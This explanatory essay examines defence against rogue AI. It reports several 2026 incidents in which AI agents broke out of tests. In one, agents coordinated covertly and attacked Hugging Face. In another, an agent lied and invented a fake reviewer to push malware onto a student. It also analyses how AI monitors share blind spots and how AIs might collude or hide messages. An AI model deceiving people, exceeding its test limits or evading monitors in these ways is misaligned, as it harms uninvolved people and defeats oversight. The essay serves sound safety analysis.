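People may not build a defence even when they could build it in time. Yudkowsky asks those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead to show him the AI that talks people out of chatbot-induced delusions, and to explain why nobody built it before the problem appeared. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects defences to appear automatically. It applies less to defences that somebody will pay for, and Buterin notes that protection against scams already has a natural market.

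A defending AI also needs permission to act. If somebody takes a minute to approve each of its actions, an intruder that acts once a second can act 60 times during each approval. The staff could let the AI suspend suspicious accounts for an hour without asking, but make irreversible decisions themselves. The more authority they give it, the more damage an attacker could do by taking it over. For this reason, Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. An air filter, for example, makes an airborne attack less effective, and nobody can use it to seize power. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

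### Attack and defence in software and biology

The offence-defence balance in a domain is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin says that a sea power on an island is more likely to value freedom and trade, whereas people on the Mongolian steppes have to conquer or be conquered. A domain where defence is easy lets weaker parties survive without striking first.

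Buterin thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in software, although he admits this is more optimistic than the usual view among experts. At first, if only an attacker has a superhuman bug finder, the attacker will find many bugs. Once everyone has one, developers can run it on their code before releasing it. He expects some bugs to remain where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, and in programs where security matters little. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

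The defender's advantage is that it gets to search first. Suppose that a new program has 20 serious flaws, that the developer finds and repairs each with a probability of 95%, and that an attacker then finds each remaining flaw with a probability of 95%. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.95)^{20} \approx 62\%$$

Equally good tools don't protect the developer if the two sides miss flaws independently. If the developer finds 99.9% of the flaws, the attacker's chance of finding one the developer missed falls to about 2%. That chance may also be low if both sides use the same tool, because the attacker will tend to miss the same flaws. Old software remains a problem, since somebody has to repair it and install the repair on every machine.

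Biology looks much better for the attacker. A developer can send a software patch to a million computers almost for free, but people have to install air filters building by building, and nobody can quickly redesign the human body. The attacker can choose when and where to release a pathogen, while the defenders have to protect billions of people all the time. Buterin's measures would narrow this advantage, but his own assessment of biological war suggests they wouldn't remove it. A rogue AI could attack in whichever domain favoured it most, so excellent software security would not be enough if people were still poorly protected from airborne pathogens.

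### Many weaker systems against a stronger one

If the best AI is hostile, defenders may have to rely on greater numbers of weaker ones. Numbers help most with work that many systems can share, such as watching a network. Suppose that a strong defending AI would notice 90% of intrusions, and that each weaker system notices 20%. If *n* weaker systems miss intrusions independently, together they notice

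$$1 - 0.8^n$$

which passes 90% with 11 systems. But if there is some type of intrusion that none of them can recognise, adding more systems doesn't help. A clever intruder would look for a type that they all miss. It could also create false alarms to keep them busy elsewhere.

Having more defenders helps much less when they need an idea that none of them can think of. A hundred novices who vote on each move will not beat a chess champion. But they could still check whether a suggested move is legal, and many defensive jobs involve checking. For example, Buterin's personal AI has to notice that the figures in a persuasive speech are false, not invent such a speech itself.

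Kokotajlo thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the strongest ones are trustworthy, but very dangerous the other way round. Taylor's theorem is consistent with his view because it assumes that every player can take the same actions. If only the rogue AI is clever enough to carry out its strategy, the other 99% can't copy it.

Even so, having 99% of the resources would give people time. Suppose that people and their weaker AIs increase their resources by 10% a year while the rogue AI doubles its 1% every year. It catches up after *t* years, where

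$$99 \times 1.1^t = 2^t, \quad \text{or} \quad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(2/1.1)} \approx 7.7$$

If the rogue AI's resources grow by only 20% a year, it takes about 53 years to catch up. In both cases, the defenders would eventually lose if they only tried to grow alongside it, so they would need to shut it down while they still had the majority.

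## AI attackers and defenders in computer security

Twice in July 2026, AI agents taking a test attacked people and companies outside it without being told to. These attacks are the closest thing so far to a contest with a rogue AI, so they offer some evidence about whether human knowledge or automated defence does more to stop one. But the agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, and they were trying to pass their tests rather than take over the world.

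### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and others on an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to see what the models could do without them.

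OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other, and then a way to access the internet.

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. About 700 took part in all, including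 many that recognised the attack was outside their task.

The agents also coordinated poorly. One handed out hundreds of assignments, but others duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's experiments. According to OpenAI, they still ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

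Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's estimate that it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. If a person needs a minute to judge an action, six people could have kept up, but they would first have had to pick out those actions from everything Hugging Face's staff and customers were doing that day.

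Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. The attack had already slowed by then, from 320 actions an hour on Saturday to an average of about 80 an hour on the last day. Wijk and colleagues explain that many agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and that the break-in had produced little of use for cheating on the test. So the defenders probably caused only a small part of the decline. A rogue AI without a time limit might have continued at Saturday's pace.

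### Warnings that people misjudged

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and the connection between several of them revealed the break-in. However, according to noze's summary of the longer account that Hugging Face published on 27 July, several tools produced signals, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody put them together during the attack. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

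OpenAI had more warnings over a longer period. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the security response in July did not grasp what this meant |
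| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after agents had overloaded a shared service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and restarted security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests |

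In June, an automated tool detected the agents, and the staff worked out that the agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. The staff misjudged this information, and 22 days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. A defending AI with permission to pause a test might have shortened the delay, but a better detector would not have, because the staff already had the information they needed. If a break-in at another company is 1,000 times as harmful as a day's pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the break-in.

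For several days, Hugging Face knew about an intruder but not where it came from, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but didn't realize they had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that one of OpenAI's server names had appeared in its investigation. People identified the attacker a week after the attack ended, by comparing what each side privately knew.

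### What AI added to the defence

After the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the attacking agents had touched. At a minute per action, one person would need about 290 hours to read the log. Hugging Face gave it to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys within hours, work it says would usually take days. The attacking agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets involved.

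Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run themselves. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one. Defensive work with an AI may therefore require permission from the AI's maker as well as from the staff who use it.

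This is good evidence that AI can speed up an investigation. But Hugging Face only learned from the log analysis what had already happened, and the analysis would have had to run on Saturday to stop the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI had not applied that monitoring to the test, so nobody knows how quickly it would have flagged the behaviour or whether staff would have acted.

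### A mistaken belief that prolonged the attack

The agents had an important gap in their world model. To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a secret code called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any of their exercises. But they had read the public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

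OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this. Some agents already had the right flag and kept attacking Hugging Face for days, though the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI knew how the scorer worked and the agents didn't, just as the technician knows something about her breaker that the system doesn't. Her secret stops the system's plan, but OpenAI's secret made the agents more dangerous. If the agents had known, many of them would presumably have submitted their flags and stopped. A blind spot can make an AI attack someone it would otherwise have left alone, so people shouldn't assume that every gap in its knowledge helps them.

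Hugging Face misunderstood the agents too. In the passage Schneier quotes, it says they were trying to steal the solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues, who had more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The mistake hardly affected the defence, because closing the way in, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials are robust plans that work whatever the intruder wants.

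### A student and an invented engineer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In one test, between 25 and 28 July, AISI told agents to break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, although it was used in only 43 of the 122 runs.

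*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reports that the worst run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms from the test and found two real developers who had no connection with it. It wrongly concluded that if it got malicious code into their software, the simulated network would install it. As with the ExploitGym scorer, a false belief led the agent to attack people who had nothing to do with its task.

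The agent offered a bug fix with hidden malware to myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. It had carefully researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but it had no reason to expect Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Reuters (2026) reports that Demir had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for software projects to improve so he would have work to show employers. He spotted the malware and posted a warning.

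The agent told Demir that he was wrong. It then invented a German engineer called Lena Brandt, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found it safe. Demir began to doubt himself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) says that he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it. Anthropic also made the attacking model. The evaluation confirmed Demir's suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the code.

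Experiments with elite debaters found that AI is very persuasive in typed conversation, but the participants had little information beyond the conversation itself. Demir could run the code and see what it did, and the result didn't depend on how many people vouched for the code.

AISI discovered the agents independently. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff had also received an automated alert in June, so the main difference between the two cases was how staff chose to respond.

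Even so, the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring that could block an agent's actions in real time, but is now adding it.

### What one refusal can show

Demir's intervention is a good real-world example of a human surprising an AI. The agent's plan failed partly because a stranger wanted to improve his CV, which the agent could hardly have foreseen. But nobody had arranged for him to be there, and people can't base a defence on students happening to look in the right place.

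The agent also tried to recover by changing the malicious code, editing its earlier posts and claiming it had left the malware there by accident after private testing. It considered coming back under a new name. A maintainer in a hurry might have believed one of these stories.

The refusal shows that ordinary caution can defeat a capable and dishonest agent, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen. Even if maintainers caught only one such attack in 20, there would be a 5% chance of seeing this result in a single attempt. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

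Even if each project has a 90% chance of stopping an attack, an agent that tried the same attack on 22 projects would have about a 90% chance of getting into at least one, if the results were independent. Gooding likewise worries that overstretched projects would struggle if agents repeated the attack across many of them. But a public warning from one project can alert the others, and GitHub, the site that hosts the code, can suspend the accounts involved.

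AISI does not find the result very reassuring. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. On 28 September, AISI (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carries out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

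In a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly on PyPI, a public library of Python software, without human review. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. One was a security company's automated scanner, from which the package stole credentials. An automated defence can therefore be compromised if it has to open dangerous files to inspect them.

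Isolation limited the damage in other cases. During AISI's test, an agent's code ran inside at least 53 sealed-off containers that GitHub uses to process software updates, and AISI found no evidence that the code escaped. The agent also briefly gained control inside the container that Demir used for his experiment, but got no further. A container works even if its owner can't predict what the code will do, as long as the container has no flaw that the code can exploit.

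### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders would rather remove a flaw before an agent finds it. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could do this without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered programs that searched open-source software for flaws, most of which DARPA had planted, and wrote repairs.

DARPA announced that the programs together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted, and produced 11 repairs for such flaws. An attacker with the same programs could have found the 11 planted flaws that went unrepaired. At an average cost of about $152 per task, even a small software company could repeat the search regularly, but so could an attacker.

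Reported flaws and repairs were easier to judge in DARPA's competition than they usually are, because DARPA knew about the planted flaws in advance and could test the repairs against them. Maintainers of real software have to decide whether a reported flaw exists, whether it matters and whether the repair will break something else.

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a search by the AI Mythos, which reported five security flaws in curl. Checking these reports took curl's security team several hours. The team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a genuine flaw of low severity. Stenberg had expected a much longer list.

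Only one of the five flaws reported in curl was real. This is encouraging for people who think defenders will eventually have the advantage in software, because it suggests that a carefully maintained program may have few serious flaws left for an AI to find. But the security team had to check all five reports to find the real flaw. Stenberg wrote in May that he planned to publish its details with the next version of curl in late June. Users would then have to install that version before they were safe.

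When AI makes vulnerability reports easy to produce, checking them can become the bottleneck. Suppose a team receives 15 reports a week and can check 10. After a year, it has 260 unchecked reports. If one in five is genuine, as with curl, those include 52 real flaws. An attacker needs only one of them, and can test whether a flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

Attackers can find new flaws faster than defenders fix them, even when the defenders act quickly. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff blocked the weaknesses that agents had used in the shared service and told the software's maker about a previously unknown flaw. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software. Similarly, after KataGo's developers repaired one weakness, an adversary found another.

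OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent security controls, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. It also advises companies to have their own AI agents attack their systems continually, because routine changes keep introducing new gaps. This could help find the gaps, but it would add to the reports people have to check unless AI can also do much of the checking. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that AI can do this checking when a reliable test exists.

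These cases suggest that AI-assisted repair is more likely to fall behind AI-assisted discovery when people have to confirm each flaw, publish each repair and persuade users to install it. They don't show whether repair keeps pace with discovery across software in general.

### Early access for defenders

Some AI companies try to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, gives selected defenders early access to its cybersecurity capabilities. How much this helps depends on how long repairs take. Suppose that attackers get an equally capable model *h* weeks after defenders do, and that finding, repairing and installing the fix for a flaw takes *r* weeks. Users remain exposed for

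$$\max(0,\; r - h)$$

weeks. If a project needs six weeks to publish a repair and most users take another four to install it, a four-week head start still leaves six weeks of exposure. A longer head start helps only if the defenders use it, and if attackers don't obtain a comparable model from somebody else first.

Early access could also solve the problem that Hugging Face had with safety filters, since a company could approve investigators before an attack. An organisation in the middle of a break-in has no time to apply. Approval would also have to reach small organisations and individuals, because a list of important companies that might include Hugging Face would leave out a student looking for an internship. Access to ordinary models matters too, since Demir managed with a chatbot and an isolated environment.

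Removing the filters is also risky. AISI could turn them off because Anthropic and OpenAI trusted it as a testing partner, and with the filters off, its agents attacked a developer who had no part in the test. Any programme that gives defenders unfiltered models needs to contain the models as carefully as it vets their users.

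## Why a defending AI may fail

Defenders can keep a powerful model in a container while it looks for flaws in their own software, but not if it has to chase a rogue AI across other people's computers. Vermeer examines this more dangerous kind of defence in his RAND paper of November 2025. He assumes that the rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens people on a huge scale, and he asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and everywhere at once. This excludes local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre.

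Two of Vermeer's options don't involve AI. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. A data centre's walls might protect its computers, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

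The other is to shut down the internet. Its root name servers help computers turn a website's name into a numerical address. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in US territory, so the government might be able to take control of most of them quickly. But a rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise its removal without the internet.

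### Vermin and hunters

One of Vermeer's AI tools, digital vermin, would deprive the rogue AI of computing power. He credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and keep them busy with useless calculations. They would have to break into new machines and change themselves fast enough that the rogue AI couldn't wipe them out. Ideally they would have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

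If the vermin took nine tenths of the rogue AI's computing power, it might need ten days to do a day's work. This could give people valuable time, but it wouldn't remove the AI. The vermin would presumably also slow down every hospital and bank whose computers they occupied.

Vermeer's other tool, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI on each infected machine and delete it. He lists three requirements:

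1. The hunter can break into new systems and keep running there.
2. It can disrupt, contain or remove a rogue AI that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
3. It stays under human control, or is effectively aligned with people.

Vermeer thinks that breaking in would be feasible, because people would face this situation only if somebody had already built an AI with that skill. Removing the rogue AI is much more demanding. Suppose that it has 10,000 copies and the hunter deletes 99.9% of them in one day. Ten copies remain. If the hunter can't find those ten and their number doubles every day, then after ten days there are

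$$10 \times 2^{10} = 10{,}240$$

copies, slightly more than at the start. The hunter has to delete copies faster than the survivors multiply, and keep doing so until none are left.

### Independence and control

Vermeer suspects that a hunter able to beat a rogue AI could not also stay under human control. The rogue AI acts without asking permission. A hunter that has to ask may lose, but giving it the same independence may create a second rogue AI. Guardrail systems that watch the hunter don't obviously solve the problem, since whatever keeps it under control might also make it too slow or too cautious. Even if the hunter could copy all of the rogue AI's methods, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests, it would need permission to use them.

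*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar difficulty. People who use only AIs that follow simple instructions, such as an order to shoot a particular robot, might lose to an opponent that runs its whole war effort at superhuman speed. But the essay also raises the question of whether people would then have to keep building more powerful AIs forever, in case a rogue one was still hiding.

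The hunter might have a large advantage in computing power. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from many scattered devices and fight their defences to keep it. People could give the hunter whole data centres. If a system's capability depends mainly on its computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter.

How far it does so depends on the restrictions. Suppose that each of the hunter's actions takes ten seconds of computing and then a minute for somebody to approve it, or 70 seconds in all. If the hunter gets a hundred times as much computing power, each action takes

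$$\frac{10}{100} + 60 = 60.1 \text{ seconds}$$

so the hunter is only about 16% faster. Without the approvals it would be a hundred times faster. People could run many hunters at once, but then they would need more people to approve the actions.

They could save time by approving some actions in advance. For example, they might let the hunter delete any file that exactly matches the rogue AI's model, and make it ask about everything else. This would work until the rogue AI retrained itself and its files no longer matched. The hunter's advantage in computing power might not last either. A rogue AI that already runs in several data centres, like the one that locked out the technician, doesn't have to search for computing power.

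Vermeer concludes that AI tools look more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but he doubts that either of those would work and calls AI tools highly speculative. He suggests using several options in layers, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter also needs the internet to reach infected machines. His main recommendations are to prevent a crisis and to coordinate with other countries before one happens.

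### What officials lacked

Somebody would have to know that a rogue AI was responsible for an attack before deciding to release a hunter. In Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, participants first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't find out until the second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading around the world.

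Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both. A week's delay is plausible, since people also took about a week to identify the source of the attack on Hugging Face after it ended.

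Once the participants knew about the AI, those in all four runs wanted to attack it but were unsure how. They discussed everything from isolating an infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also lacked:

- a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting them all down
- a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first
- people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model
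- communications that the AI had probably not compromised
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a response plan written before the crisis.

The AI never communicated with the participants in this exercise, and they wanted to know what it was trying to do, so their own world model had an important gap. They did identify some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. People could prepare these measures in advance.

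Going by the report's summary, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Each run lasted two hours, and participants did not have to prepare. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far, but the scenario's designers had decided how far it had spread. The exercise is better evidence of what people would look for in such a crisis than of whether they would lose.

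In every run, some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI. They wanted a plan for developing and deploying defensive AI even during an attack. Developing it then would leave little time to find out what it tended to overlook.

### Checkers that miss the same attacks

People could have a second AI check the same activity to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each AI misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of attacks. If they have identical blind spots, both miss the same 10%, and the second AI adds nothing. Systems that tend to miss the same attacks have correlated errors, and most real pairs probably fall between these extremes.

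Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that shows where a pair falls. Let *c*_obs be the share of cases on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and let *c*_exp be the share that one would expect if their errors were independent. The measure is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

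Two independent checkers that each catch 90% of attacks get the same result on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. If that is how often they agree, *k* is 0. If they always agree, *k* is 1. For two checkers that each miss a fraction *m* of attacks, it follows that

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + k\,m(1-m)$$

With *m* at 10% and *k* at 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of attacks. That is fewer than one checker alone would miss, but more than five times as many as two independent checkers would miss.

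Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how confident each model is. They applied it to 130 language models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on hard questions, so the trend did not arise simply because accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong.

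Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong. The table gives the average over all pairs of models on each of two leaderboards (public rankings of models by test results).

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
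|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to make more similar mistakes. But accurate models made similar mistakes even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying a second checker from a different company may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

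These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so we can't use them to calculate how many attacks two checkers would both miss. We would also need to know how often both are wrong at once. If the only question is whether something is an attack, each case has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

An experiment on hiring by Kim and colleagues comes closer to showing what happens when people rely on many checkers. They simulated up to 20 firms that wanted to fill the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share that none of the 20 interviewed would have been

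$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$$

With language models it was about 20%, more than 60 times as high. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models were not necessarily wrong about them. But anyone who assumed the 20 decisions were independent would have badly misjudged the result.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of the best models of 2026 are even more alike. But neither study tested whether models overlook the same cyberattacks, and multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about what a security monitor would miss.

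An intruder could use its own copies of the models to search for attacks that every checker misses, much as researchers used a copy of KataGo to find the ring of stones.

Defenders might therefore do better with a second checker that is less accurate than the first but makes different mistakes. Suppose their first checker misses 10% of attacks. If they add an equally good one and *k* is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. If they add one that misses 30% of attacks, but does so independently of the first, the pair misses 10% of 30%, or 3%. The weaker checker is then the better addition, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. It might be a simple program that measures how much data leaves the building.

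Similar AI systems can also overrate each other's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct, but rated a more accurate Llama model only 67% correct. Kim and colleagues explain such results by noting that a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as right.

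A defending AI from the same developer as the rogue AI might overlook a trick because the two share blind spots. This won't always happen, since Anthropic's Claude helped a student confirm that code from another Anthropic model was malicious. The similarity could even help, because a defending AI that makes the same mistakes as the intruder can test itself to look for the intruder's weaknesses.

### Whether AI systems would collude

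A defending AI can fail by accident because of correlated errors, but it might also fail on purpose by secretly cooperating with the system it is supposed to watch. MIRI argues in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude against people.

MIRI compares the situation to a city of sociopaths that a few children are supposed to govern. The children are safe while the sociopaths fight each other, and can pay informers from a chest of treasure. But the children would probably lose power once the sociopaths could take the chest. MIRI expects AIs to try hardest to collude just before people obtain an aligned superintelligence, since this would be the misaligned AIs' last chance to control the universe's resources.

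Eric Drexler had already answered arguments of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he returned to the subject in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He accepts that each system might be untrustworthy but denies that untrustworthy systems would necessarily manage to work together, and he lists conditions that affect how hard cooperation would be.

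| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The plot can still succeed | The plot fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Only through a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

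Drexler thinks developers would have practical reasons to choose most of the right-hand column anyway. Competing systems produce better proposals, and critics with different training find more errors. A model that keeps no memory between problems gives more stable results. He recommends a kind of organisation in which AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose among them, and specialised agents carry out small steps while other systems monitor the work.

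A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose that 20 AIs could take over if all of them took part, and that any one of them could instead inform on the others. A successful takeover is worth *V* to each AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and an informer gets a reward *R*. If each AI thinks that every other one will independently join the plot with probability *q*, it gains more by joining when

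$$q^{19}\,V > R$$

If the takeover is worth 100 and the reward is 20, each AI has to be about 92% sure of every other one. If the takeover is worth 1,000, each AI only has to be about 81% sure. This supports MIRI's claim that higher stakes make collusion more likely. But with only two AIs, the figures fall to 20% and 2%, so adding AIs makes the plot much more fragile, as Drexler says.

The reward also has to be credible. An AI that expects people to lose power soon has little reason to trust their promises, which is why MIRI doubts that rewarding informers would work for long. Very capable AIs might also predict one another well enough for each to be 99% sure that any other won't inform. In that case, even in a group of 20, each AI would see about an 83% chance that none of the other 19 would inform.

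The calculation also assumes that one refusal stops the plot. Suppose instead that each of 20 AIs guards a different door and a single open door is enough for the rogue AI. If each guard has an independent 10% chance of betraying people, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

When any one of the defending AIs can take a dangerous action alone, adding more of them raises the chance of betrayal. That chance is practically zero if there are 20 and all of them must agree before acting. People should therefore give each AI the power to block a dangerous action but not to take one alone. The drawback is that a single faulty AI could then also block a necessary action.

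Independence is again the most doubtful assumption. Language models from different companies make more similar mistakes than one would expect, and they may be similar in other ways that would help them collude. But Goel and colleagues measured errors, and two systems that make the same mistakes on an exam needn't have the same goals. Developers could also give the systems opposed tasks, for example by rewarding one for finding faults in another's work.

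Drexler's argument concerns AIs that answer questions, and a hunter is a harder case. People would probably release thousands of identical copies of it, which would have to communicate freely, observe each other's actions and remember what they learn. Almost all of these conditions make collusion easier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position, and they cooperated even though OpenAI had meant each one to work alone. Drexler's method therefore looks more promising for checking a hunter's design before its release than for supervising the hunter during a fight.

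MIRI says that AIs can already send each other secret messages, even if developers trained them separately. If so, limiting communication will be harder than Drexler suggests, because systems may hide messages in ordinary text. But a plot among many systems with different goals would require much more than hidden messages, since any of the systems could gain by exposing it. Nobody has tested either side's claim on superintelligent systems, and tests on weaker ones can't settle the disagreement.

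MIRI also argues that if people can't get one AI to do good work, adding more AIs is unlikely to help. That is too sweeping, because banks get fairly reliable work from employees they don't fully trust by requiring two signatures and sending in auditors. However, a bank's auditors are about as clever as its employees, whereas people judging a dispute between two superintelligences might not be able to tell which was right.

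### A guard without goals

MIRI raises a further problem with AI monitors. A monitor has to be smart enough to see through the tricks of the AI it watches, but one that smart might betray people itself. This closely resembles Vermeer's dilemma about the hunter, and both arguments assume that a very capable system could have aims of its own.

In 2025, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a way around this assumption with Scientist AI, a guard that would have no goals of its own. Vermeer lists their paper among proposals to prevent an AI from going rogue, but such a guard could also supervise a hunter. It would only have to judge the hunter's proposed actions, so it would not need the independence that the hunter would need to fight.

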